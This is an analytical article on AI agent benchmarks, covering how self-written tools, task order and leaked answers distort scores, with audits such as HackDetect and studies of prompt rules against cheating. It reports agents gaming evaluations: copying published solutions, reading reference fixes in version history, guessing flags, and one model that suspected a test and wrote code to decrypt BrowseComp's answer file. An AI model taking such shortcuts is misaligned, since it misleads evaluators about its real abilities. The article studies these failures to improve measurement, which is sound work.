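Self-written tools can raise a score or change what it measures, and either can happen without the other. Live-SWE-agent's editing program, for example, makes its bug fixing more reliable, which can raise its score, but the score still measures much the same thing because the agent is still fixing bugs. Now suppose a test is meant to show whether an agent can operate a spreadsheet program with a mouse, and an agent that could have done so writes a script instead. It earns the same point, but the evaluator learns about its scripting and not its use of the mouse.

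Running a benchmark with and without tools shows how much the score changes, but not whether it still measures the same thing. Determining that requires a different kind of evidence, and much less of it exists.

### When the agent wrote the tool, and who helped

In the simplest case, the agent writes a tool and discards it within one task. Every task starts from the same state, so the score is an average over separate attempts. It measures how often the model can do such a task with a computer when it has to build anything it needs from scratch.

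If the agent keeps its tools for later tasks, the score measures how well it works through a particular series of tasks. Suppose that on task 3 it writes a program for reading log files, then uses it again on tasks 8, 15 and 40. If the agent scores 70%, a fresh copy may not have a 70% chance on a task picked at random, because it wouldn't have the program. The score is closer to a forecast of how the agent would do over its first weeks in a job, provided similar tasks recur about as often in the job as in the benchmark.

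An agent can also prepare a library of tools on public tasks before the test begins. If the library then stays fixed, the test tasks no longer affect one another. The score measures the model and the library together, and it depends on how closely the public tasks resemble the test. The cost of running the test doesn't include the cost of building the library. A library that costs $600 to build and saves $2 per task breaks even after 300 tasks, so it loses $400 on a benchmark of 100 tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compares costs only for tools that agents make during the test, because a fair treatment of prepared libraries would need different accounting.

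Finally, a person may help write the tool, or just supply the idea for it, and the score then reflects that person's contribution as well as the model's. A single score can't separate the two, so the evaluator's only option is to run the model without the help as well and publish both results.

Real systems mix these cases. For example, Agno gave a small Gemini model the notes that GPT-5.6 had written in earlier play, so the resulting score depended on both models and on some prior experience of the games.

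### Why the order of tasks starts to matter

When tools carry over between tasks, an agent's work on one task can affect its result on another. Evaluators then can't properly run all the tasks at the same time, repeat a single task after a crash, or estimate the noise in the score from the number of tasks, because all three rely on the usual assumption that tasks are independent.

Self-written tools can make a benchmark score much noisier. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If the tasks are independent, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. Now suppose the agent writes a tool early on that many later tasks use, and in some runs the tool has a bug. Those tasks then tend to succeed or fail together. If the average correlation between two tasks is ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1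 + 99ρ. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation to about 11 points. Adding tasks would barely reduce it, because the new tasks would depend on the same tool.

Crashes are also harder to repair. If a website goes down during task 12, the agent may never write the tool it would have used on later tasks. Repeating task 12 at the end corrects its result but not the results of the tasks that followed. Hajimiri and colleagues dealt with this by repeating an affected task before the agent went on to the next one.

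Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested the effect of task order directly. They studied two methods that keep written advice from earlier tasks, mostly with GPT-5-mini. One of their benchmarks was WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on simulated shopping, forum and software-development sites. Parts of WebArena run from easy to hard, probably because the task writers began with simple ones. In that default order, a method called ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance over three runs. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower on average than the same agent with no memory.

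A method that an agent saves on one task can change what later tasks measure. In one example, WebArena tasks asked for the distance between two places, which the agent should look up on a map site. The site sometimes failed to load in time, so the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. This occasionally gave an accepted answer, and the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run it did so, the more often it used the formula afterwards. On those later tasks, the score depended less on whether the agent could use a map site.

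Ye and colleagues also found that the spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. Each spread comes from only three runs, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence, but the overall direction is fairly consistent. They recommend several complete runs in randomised orders.

Their methods store text, and programs may behave differently. An agent can test a program before saving it, which is harder with advice. But a faulty program can return a plausible number every time, and an agent may rely on it more than on a note.

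Some evidence also favours keeping tools. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that explore a simulated world over many thousands of steps and save their own procedures. One agent called a saved procedure nine times with different inputs within about 850 steps, and agents that could reuse such procedures finished new tasks faster than agents that couldn't. In another test, fresh agents inherited an earlier agent's memory from different points in its run. Those whose memory recorded where the necessary ore lay almost always succeeded, while those with a memory from before that discovery did no better than agents with none. The successful agents in this second test benefited from knowledge of one particular world, which would be of little use in a world with its ore somewhere else.

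### What a difference between two scores means

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers measure the benefit of tools and reusable skills, and finds that similar-looking gains often answer different questions. The review starts from the expected result on a single task. Write μ_a(x) for the average outcome on task x over many runs of an agent with set-up a. If the agent would pass the task six times in ten in the long run, μ_a(x) is 0.6. The *total effect* of using set-up a instead of set-up a′ is then the average difference over all tasks:

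τ = E_x[μ_a(x) − μ_a′(x)]

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, and letting the agent write tools raises its chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 on the first, leaves it at 0.5 on the second and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6 on the third. The total effect is (0.6 + 0 − 0.3)/3, or a gain of 10 percentage points, even though the agent does worse on the third task.

The total effect of letting an agent write tools includes everything else that changes as a result. An agent that writes tools usually takes more steps and reads longer prompts, and this extra computation may account for some of the improvement. Zhang argues that this is not a flaw when deciding whether to deploy the feature as it stands, since anyone who turns it on will get the extra computation too.

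A comparison under an equal budget shows which set-up does better when neither may use more than a certain amount. The evaluator has to fix that cap beforehand, together with a rule for how each set-up may use it. Picking out runs that happened to use the same amount isn't enough, because this partly selects runs by luck. An agent whose first tool fails, for example, will use more of its budget on debugging.

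When an agent keeps its tools from one task to the next, its chance of solving task x depends on which tasks came before it, so even μ_a(x) is incomplete. The evaluator must either report the task order or average over many orders.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, an evaluator tests one model in four set-ups. The model solves 40 tasks when it can't write code. It solves 55 when it still can't write code but gets as much computation as a tool-writing agent would use. When it can write code but must write new tools for each task, it solves 70. When it can also keep its tools from one task to the next, it solves 78.

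| Comparison | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| More computation against no code | 15 | What does the model gain from extra computation alone? |
| Fresh tools against no code | 30 | What happens if someone switches on tool-writing, with all the computation it uses? |
| Fresh tools against more computation | 15 | At the larger budget, is it better to let the model write tools? |
| Kept tools against fresh tools | 8 | What does keeping the tools add, for this order of tasks? |
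| Kept tools against no code | 38 | What does the whole package add? |

How much of the 30-point gain is attributed to computation and how much to tools depends on which one the evaluator adds first. If computation comes first, each accounts for half. Suppose the evaluator also tests tool-writing at the original small budget, and the model solves only 42 tasks because it keeps running out of steps before its tools work. Tool-writing then adds 2 tasks at the small budget and 15 at the large one, while extra computation adds 15 without tools and 28 with them. At least 13 of the 30 tasks come from having both, and no division of those 13 between tools and computation is more correct than another.

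The differences are also net figures. The rise from 55 to 70 could mean 15 new successes, or 25 new successes and 10 new failures. Even in the second case, the evaluator couldn't say that tools had caused those 10 failures. In Zhang's example, two set-ups each have a 50% chance of passing a task. If each runs once, independently, the chance that the first passes and the second fails is one in four. Across 100 such tasks, about 25 would seem to get worse under the second set-up, although the chance of success is the same. With three runs of each set-up, about 34 would still have a lower average under the second.

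The gain of 8 tasks from keeping tools is the least certain result. If the tasks were independent, the difference between two single runs with these scores could have a standard deviation of up to about six tasks, and it may well be larger when tools are kept.

### More steps instead of more tools

Hajimiri and colleagues made an equal-budget comparison of this kind, or something close to it. On 655 WebArena tasks, they compared a plain agent allowed 15 steps per task with agents allowed only 10 steps but given one of three add-ons for learning from earlier tasks. Two of the add-ons store text. The third, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), makes tools by writing Python functions that bundle a series of clicks and keystrokes. The table gives averages over three runs, with usage in thousands of tokens per task.

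| Model | Solved, plain agent | Solved, ASI | Tokens, plain agent | Tokens, ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 41.0% | 73.6 | 107.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 29.0% | 90.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 40.2% | 95.5 | 125.8 |

The plain agent did better with every model and used fewer tokens, even though it took more steps. ASI uses tokens to write and check its functions, and then to list the saved ones in the prompt at every step.

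The clearest case of a gain that disappears when the plain agent gets more steps comes from the 182 tasks on a shop's administration panel. With Gemini 3 Flash and 10 steps, the plain agent solved 48.7% of them and ASI solved 52.8%, an apparent gain of about four points from self-written tools. With 15 steps, the plain agent solved 57.1%.

Over all 655 tasks, though, the tools didn't help Gemini 3 Flash on average, even before the plain agent got its extra steps. Weighted by the number of tasks on each of the four websites, the plain agent's success rate with only 10 steps was 41.4%, slightly higher than ASI's.

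Part of the reason is specific to websites. ASI's functions refer to buttons and text boxes by ID numbers, which can change whenever the page updates, so a saved function may click the right button and then type into the wrong box. An agent that looks at the page before every action doesn't have this problem, and neither does a program that reads log files. The result is therefore a weaker guide to benchmarks of programming or data analysis.

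Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets match only roughly, because the plain agent occasionally spent more than the agents it was compared with. They also removed duplicated text from the plain agent's view of each page to save tokens, but it beat all three add-ons even without this change. Their tasks seldom require information from earlier tasks, and they expect that add-ons that learn could do better on tasks that do.

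The best alternative use of the budget seems to depend on the model. *Hippo* (2026) reports that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, a larger step budget raised WebArena scores by an average of only 0.9%. Fresh attempts helped more. The model passed 64.3% of the time on a single attempt, and passed 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. *Hippo* concludes that a self-improvement method has to beat simple retries to show that it works. This is sensible, but retries help only if the agent learns which attempt succeeded, so a fair comparison must give the self-improving agent the same feedback. The figure of 55 in the invented benchmark could likewise be higher or lower, depending on whether the evaluator used the extra computation for longer attempts or for more of them.

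### Tools written before the work begins

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much prepared material improves agents' performance across 87 tasks in areas such as finance, natural science and software engineering. The material comes as "skills", which are folders of written instructions that may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. A skill can therefore include tools, but it is usually mostly advice.

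With skills that people had selected and checked, the average pass rate over 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The increase measures the effect of human help. In one task, for example, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. Without the skill, they improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which gave the probability distribution that US government hydrologists use and the function calls for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The models could already write the code, but they didn't know, or didn't think of, the standard method.

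The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help on ordinary tasks, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of well above average quality. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks and found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and again when unrelated skills were mixed in.

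Li and colleagues also had models write their own skills, using three of the 18 combinations. In one session, the model read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve the task. In a separate session, a fresh copy of the model attempted the task with those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
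| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with self-written skills than with none. Li and colleagues read a small number of traces and found that poor tools were only part of the reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never mentioned the skills. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the attempt. The model had already produced a correct file in a temporary folder but, as instructed, hadn't submitted it.

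Some of the skills were simply wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, a model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and put the conversion into a script. The next session ran the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The benchmark's grader has since begun to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this failure is partly a matter of an unclear task.)

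The clearest success was no better evidence of tool-making. For a task about a faulty web application, the self-written skill listed the application's faulty parts and the items the grader would check. The agent passed every time with this skill and failed every time with the human-selected one, which gave only general guidance and measuring tools. Li and colleagues call this leakage, because the model had written an answer key for one task instead of a method for a type of task.

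The size of the loss has also changed between versions of the study. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version with 86 tasks and seven combinations, in which self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points. Neither version found a benefit, but the estimated loss changed too much between them to be relied on heavily.

These results also provide little evidence about tools that an agent writes in the middle of a task. The model in the writing session had to predict which tools would be useful before anyone had tried to solve the problem. Live-SWE-agent instead lets the agent start work on a bug and write a tool when it finds a need for one, which may be why its results were better.

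### Scripts in a test of the graphical interface

Self-written tools are more likely to change what a score measures on OSWorld. Its 361 tasks require an agent to use a Linux computer with ordinary programs for documents, spreadsheets, images and web browsing. Most people would take the score to show how well an agent can use such programs by pointing, clicking and typing. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and concluded that about 15% need only a terminal. On a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts.

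For example, in one OSWorld task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python. OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so both methods earn the same credit.

As a result, agents with the same score can have quite different abilities. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Scripts can handle 45 of them, and the other 55 need the graphical interface. One agent solves all 45 scriptable tasks and 15 of the others. A second agent solves 27 of the scriptable tasks and 33 of the others. Both score 60%, but on the tasks that need the graphical interface, the first agent succeeds 27% of the time and the second 60%.

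Withholding a code tool doesn't reliably prevent this. In OSWorld, models already write Python to control the mouse and keyboard, and the machine has an internet connection. Epoch AI found that some models downloaded software packages for editing spreadsheets even though their harness included no tool for running code. It cites Claude Sonnet 4 as an example but didn't count how often this happened.

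Epoch AI's percentages depend on judgement, since one author classified every task and the other checked a random sample. The percentages also describe what agents could do with scripts, which may differ from what they actually did. Still, Epoch AI found that agents with code execution scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents that used only the graphical interface. Some of that lead could come from better models or harnesses, but scripting is an obvious explanation for much of it.

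### The reply that people use tools at work

A natural objection is that it doesn't matter whether agents write their own tools, because people use tools at work too. An office manager who wants blank cells filled won't care whether the agent clicked or wrote a script, and may well prefer the script. On this view, a benchmark that banned scripts would test something nobody needs.

This is a good argument when the score is supposed to predict how useful an agent will be at similar work. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a broad test of computer use, and only asks readers to interpret the score accordingly. The argument doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent can operate a booking system through its screens alone, because success with scripts is weak evidence of that, however sensible the scripts were. It also doesn't help when the score is a comparison with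 people who had no such tools, as on ARC-AGI-3.

The comparison with work also doesn't settle which tools to allow, because people at work normally write throwaway scripts, keep their best ones for years, prepare tools before a job starts and borrow tools from colleagues. An evaluator who appeals to realism should therefore make the rest of the test realistic too. A fixed series of tasks that runs from easy to hard isn't much like a working week, and the test should also reflect how often similar tasks come up and what the time spent on tools costs.

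Allowing self-written tools seems the better default for most tests of practical work. But the evaluator should say which kind of self-written tool the agent could use, and report results for tasks that scripts can handle separately from the rest.

### An experiment for a given benchmark

An evaluator could find out how self-written tools affect a particular benchmark by testing several models in the following way.

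1. Write down the ability that the score should represent, before seeing any results.
2. Run each model with and without tool-writing, under both a small and a large spending cap fixed in advance. The agents without tools should be free to spend their budget on longer attempts or on retries, whichever works better in a pilot.
3. To study kept tools, repeat the whole series in several random orders. Then freeze each library and test it on new tasks, one at a time, against the same model with an empty library.
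4. Give the same models a second set of tasks that require the ability from step 1 but that no script can complete.

Step 2 gives the total effect and the equal-budget comparison, and shows whether the effects of tools and computation depend on each other. With 100 independent tasks, the difference between two single runs can easily be off by six or seven points, but the average difference over ten pairs of runs would usually be within about four points of the true difference. Step 3 needs more runs, because each order of the tasks counts as only one observation, however many tasks it contains.

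Step 4 tests what the score means. If the models that do best with tools also do best on tasks where scripts are useless, the tools have probably made them better at the ability the evaluator had in mind, or at least haven't hidden it. If the ranking does not hold on those tasks, the original score largely measured how well the models write tools. Hajimiri and colleagues studied budgets and Ye and colleagues studied task order, but neither study included such a check. It would take little work to try on OSWorld, since Epoch AI has already sorted the tasks.

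## How permitted tools let agents reach the answers

An agent's tools sometimes lead it to an existing answer, which lets it skip the work altogether. By contrast, an agent that uses a script to fill blank cells on OSWorld still fills them itself.

An agent can reach the answers through ordinary steps. A web search may find a published fix, as in the earlier example of a bug in a public library. The agent can also use its shell to read a project's files, which may include a record of every later change. If it can run code, it may be able to open a file that its other tools can't read and that may contain the reference answers.

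### What CAISI found in its own runs

CAISI searched its old traces with a language model, and people then checked every successful case the model flagged. Cybench's exercises come from past hacking competitions, whose participants often publish solutions afterwards. On the 40 exercises, CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 using a solution from the web and one of o3 doing so. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 succeeded in two cases by looking up a newer version of the code, and no other model did.

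In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman put the Cybench cases at 0.3% of the logs, compared with the 0.1% already mentioned for SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases, and both pool all the models. CAISI seems to have run five models on SWE-bench Verified, each model once per task, so o3's two cases come to 0.1% of all runs but 0.4% of o3's runs.

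The models date from 2025 or earlier, and only the newer, more capable ones found Cybench solutions online. This may mean the problem gets worse as models become more capable, but four cases are too few to show a trend.

Attempts were much more common than successes. For example, every model tried to guess at least one Cybench flag without doing the exercise, but none guessed correctly. The percentages therefore measure how much the scores were affected and don't show how often agents look for a way around the task.

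### Answers on the open web

Search agents can also find the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied this in three search agents from the company Perplexity. The designers of Humanity's Last Exam restrict access to their dataset on HuggingFace, a site where researchers share data and models, but other people had uploaded open copies. An agent that searched for a question could find one of these copies, with the answer next to the question. Han and colleagues call this *search-time contamination*, to distinguish it from the older problem of test answers in a model's training data. In one trace, the agent compared its own answer with the one it had found, then submitted the latter.

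A question counted as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a link to a HuggingFace copy of the benchmark. The contamination rate on Humanity's Last Exam was about 3.4% for each of the three agents. It was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Han and colleagues then blocked HuggingFace and gave the agents the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than a comparison with uncontaminated questions, which might be harder. But the drop applies only to the contaminated questions. If it is 15 percentage points, as seems likely, it lowers the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point, which matters mainly when two models have nearly equal scores.

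Blocking one site doesn't remove copies on other sites. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages evidently helped, and some of them may have contained the questions. But Perplexity's date filter is incomplete, and newer pages can also contain legitimate information.

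The 3% figure may not apply to other companies' agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a HuggingFace link, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Agents could still find answers elsewhere. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 medical exam questions from MedQA. For 60 of them, it opened a page with both the question and the answer. Exam preparation sites have copied such questions for years, and a check for HuggingFace links would miss those sites.

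Most of Wang and colleagues' experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full traces they could read. A language model judged whether the pages the agent opened revealed the answer. By their count, the agent opened such pages on about 1% of questions in MedXpertQA, a newer medical benchmark, and on 24% in the older MedMCQA.

They report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high an estimate of what leaked answers contributed, because the agent found an explicit answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add at most about two points. The 4% matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches returned no benchmark-related links (20.8%). This comparison works only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedQA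 and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without such links.

### Answers in the test environment

Turning off the network doesn't stop agents from finding an answer that is already inside the sandbox. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach.

A project's version history is a more widespread source of leaks. It records every change to the code, and agents have good reason to read it because past changes often explain why the code is written as it is. SWE-bench tasks come from real past repairs, so a sandbox with the complete history also contains the fix.

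After other users of SWE-bench Verified reported this leak, CAISI looked for it in its own traces. Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later changes, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. For its SWE-bench runs, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access.

The leak seems to have mattered more on SWE-bench Pro. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, a startup that had just released a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve found that the SWE-bench Pro sandboxes included the full history, including the reference solutions. It marked runs that had passed by reading the answer as "CHEATED". According to Mentat, Datacurve attributed nearly a fifth of one Claude Opus version's passes to reading the answer and found no such behaviour in OpenAI's models.

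AI Engineer's summary of a later Datacurve talk reports how often models tried to recover a solution from the history, whether or not they succeeded. The rates were 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The "nearly a fifth" and the 18% may be the same figure, described once as passes and once as attempts. The distinction matters because an agent can search the history, find nothing useful and still write the repair itself. The summary doesn't give the number of runs or separate SWE-bench Pro from other benchmarks.

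Datacurve's findings are reasonable evidence that Claude models used the leak far more often than the others, but they don't show how many points the leak added to those models' scores. Datacurve also sells coding data to AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that an established test is faulty. Mentat reports that an outside audit found a related problem in Datacurve's own test, DeepSWE, where the testers had let the model see the tests that would decide whether it passed.

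Shao and colleagues document a clear case of an agent successfully using the answers on SWE-bench Pro. The task was to fix Ansible, a program for managing servers, and the sandbox contained both the finished fix and the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 read both, ran the tests and confirmed that the files it was about to submit were identical to the fixed versions.

A tool can also give agents access to more than the evaluator realises. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 140 questions about research projects in a simulated workplace, where they have to search chat messages, documents and code repositories for the answers. During development, Li and colleagues gave the agents an access token for private repositories that also opened the repository containing all the questions and reference answers. Some agents retrieved the answers from it. Li and colleagues call these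 instances rare but give no count.

They compare the behaviour to a model recognising that it is being tested. That may be right, but searching repositories was part of the task, so an agent might find this one without suspecting a test.

### BrowseComp and the agent's own program

In these cases, the agent reached an answer through a supplied tool and could read it directly. In a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long web research, the agent also had to write a program to read the answers.

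Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp in a multi-agent set-up, and an improved check later flagged 11 questions with unintended solutions. According to pkm-wiki's *Eval Awareness in Web-Enabled Benchmarks*, nine of these were ordinary leaks, in which the agent found the answer on the public web. In the other two, the model began to suspect that the question came from a test, worked out which test and looked for the answers.

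The model found the file of answers, but the benchmark's designers had encrypted it. The Decoder reports that the model wrote its own program to decrypt the file and obtained all 1,266 answers. It couldn't have read them without code execution. An evaluator who considered web search and code execution separately could easily have approved both, since the risk came from using them together.

The effect on the scores was small. When Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the 11 questions, Opus 4.6 still answered 8 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 5 of its own 11 flagged questions correctly, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

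In single-agent runs, Anthropic's improved check also found three cases for Opus 4.6 and nine for Sonnet 4.6 that the original check had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which probably lowers the scores slightly too much, since the models might have solved some of the questions properly.

### Exposure, use and credit

Counting suspicious traces isn't enough, as the eight answers that held up in the rerun show. An agent can find an answer it would have worked out anyway, or have access to an answer and never look at it.

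Shao and colleagues try to separate these cases with an audit method called HackDetect. It checks protocol validity, that is, whether earning the score still requires the ability under test. The "protocol" is everything between the task and the score, including what the agent can see and change, how the grader works, and how anyone checks that the agent earned its points as intended. To conclude that a score is misleading, the auditor normally has to establish three facts:

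- *Exposure*: the test put an answer, or some other shortcut to the score, within the agent's reach.
- *Use*: the agent used it.
- *Credit*: the grader gave points for the result.

An agent may be able to reach the answers without using them. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables, and the expected results were in a folder it could read. The agent never opened these results and wrote a genuine program, so its score was sound even though the sandbox had a serious flaw. A leak also does not inflate the score if an agent copies a leaked answer into its submission but gets no points for it.

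HackDetect works on saved records after a run has finished:

1. It establishes from the benchmark's documentation what the task should measure, what the agent may use and what should stay hidden.
2. A filter picks out parts of the trace that might matter, such as a look into a private folder. It accepts many false alarms so that it misses less.
3. A language model, by default GPT-5.5, judges each candidate separately for exposure, use and credit. It can read the saved files but can't run anything.
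4. Software checks that the evidence cited by the judge actually exists in the records.

Shao and colleagues make an exception when the fault lies entirely in the grader. On WildClawBench, an agent asked to summarise a book chapter read the chapter, submitted nothing and received full marks. The agent had used no shortcut, but its score was meaningless.

### The audit of 2,385 traces

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. A trace is positive if it has a well-supported finding that bears on the score. The rate of positive traces varied so much between benchmarks that an overall percentage would mean little. The table groups the results by how the team obtained the traces.

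| Traces | Audited | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Five benchmarks, suspicious traces only | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
| Four other public benchmarks | 396 | 18 | 4.5% |
| Internal test suites | 981 | 3 | 0.3% |

Frontier Science, a set of research problems, accounts for over three-quarters of the positive traces. In most of these, the agent found the scientific paper behind the problem and copied the solution. The 494 traces are the passing ones out of 960 attempts, so the positives make up about a third of all attempts.

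AutoLab's percentage is similar, but it measures the share of tasks with a weakness, not the share with an inflated score. All 24 of its positive tasks contained a shortcut, but the agent didn't always take it. The program for combining tables counts as one of the 24, although its score was sound.

For the SWE-bench family, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench, Shao and colleagues audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so the 11.5% figure doesn't measure how common the problem is on those benchmarks. The true rate is probably lower.

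The internal suites had by far the lowest rate. Some of the audit's authors work at Tencent, and the suites appear to be the company's own, so a repeat of this part by an outside group would be useful. The low rate is still plausible, because a private test has no published answers for an agent to find. Of 352 traces from various benchmarks that Shao and colleagues classified as misleading, 303 involved an answer or solution that was already public.

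### How much the shortcuts add

To measure the effect of a shortcut, Shao and colleagues define the *Mislead gap*:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

Here S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In one task, the agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The order in which the data listed the variables happened to give away the direction of cause and effect. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so

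G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621.

Nearly all of the higher score came from the shortcut. The calculation needs a fair value for S_intended, such as one from a rerun with the loophole closed. Shao and colleagues had such a value in only five cases.

| Case | Source of the inflated score | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, first case | A loophole in the evaluation software | 0.859 |
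| EdgeBench, second case | Feedback that revealed hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Cause-and-effect task | Order of the variables | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Published solutions | 0.447 |

Averaging these gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 wouldn't show how inflated benchmark scores are in general, because the cases are not a random sample. Shao and colleagues built the cause-and-effect task to show that such a shortcut could work, and EdgeBench's designers found and reported the two EdgeBench cases while building the benchmark. A grader accepting an empty submission is also a very different fault from a solution being on the web.

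The Frontier Science figure has another weakness. It equals the difference between traces that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the remaining traces, which averaged 0.403, although Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison on the same tasks with and without the source. Runs that found the paper may have differed from the others in other ways.

Smaller gaps are possible. Opus 4.6 answered 11 of its flagged BrowseComp questions correctly at first and 8 of those 11 in the rerun, a gap of 1 − 8/11, or 0.27. The gap for Sonnet 4.6 was 1 − 5/11, or 0.55. Han and colleagues' result corresponds to a gap of about 0.15, although some of their agents may have retrieved a leaked copy without using it.

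A benchmark's total score also depends on how many tasks the shortcut affects, so a mild loophole on half the tasks can raise the total more than a severe one on a single task. If the shortcut affects 5% of equally weighted tasks and the average gap on those is 0.6, the total rises by 3 percentage points. On BrowseComp, a gap of 0.27 on 11 of 1,266 questions comes to 0.24 points, the same as the correction Anthropic made for Opus 4.6.

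### A language model as the judge

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect's decisions with their own labels on 53 Frontier Science traces. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 traces they had labeled as copying from the source. It also flagged 2 of the 12 traces in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 29/31, or 0.94, and its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 29/38, or 0.76. Because it missed 9 cases and wrongly flagged only 2, the 67% for Frontier Science may be too low.

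HackDetect's high precision might not hold on a benchmark where cheating is rare. It wrongly flagged two of 12 clean traces, an error rate of 17%. If 50 of 1,000 traces were real cases, the same error rates would lead it to flag 38 of them along with about 158 clean traces, and about four in five flags would be wrong. Its error rate on clean traces must be much lower on some benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 820 traces across MLS-Bench Lite and four of the internal suites. Its results also matched human labels on all 21 traces in a separate MLS-Bench check, including some in which the agent had read a hidden file without using it. But Shao and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for SWE-bench or AutoLab, so the audit's accuracy there is harder to judge.

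GPT-5.5 was also one of the two models whose Frontier Science traces they audited. If it judged those traces too, it may have been lenient towards its own work. There is little sign of this in the rates, which were 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for the other model, Kimi K2.6, a difference small enough to be chance. Using a second judge from another developer would test this better.

Shao and colleagues left answers from memory outside the scope of the audit. In the remaining 3 of the 53 hand-labelled traces, the agent had apparently recalled the answer without calling any tool, and HackDetect flagged none of them.

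## Whether written rules are enough to stop forbidden tool use

An evaluator can do little about answers a model remembers, but can easily add a sentence to the prompt telling it not to search for them. The search tool stays available for legitimate uses, so the agent can still look up the answers. Several groups have measured how often agents do this, and the results suggest that written rules greatly reduce forbidden searches but don't eliminate them.

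### The same exercises under three prompts

The best evidence on the effect of the wording comes from Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*. They work for dreadnode, a security company, and they ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 Cybench exercises of medium difficulty. Every agent had a shell, Python, file tools and web search, with up to 30 minutes for each exercise. Only the prompt changed between the three conditions:

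- With no rule, the prompt didn't mention cheating.
- The standard rule told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability. It forbade searching the internet for the flag or a solution, and looking for the flag in the test software.
- The severe rule listed the forbidden actions, announced that the run was monitored, and warned that any violation meant automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

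| | No rule | Standard rule | Severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

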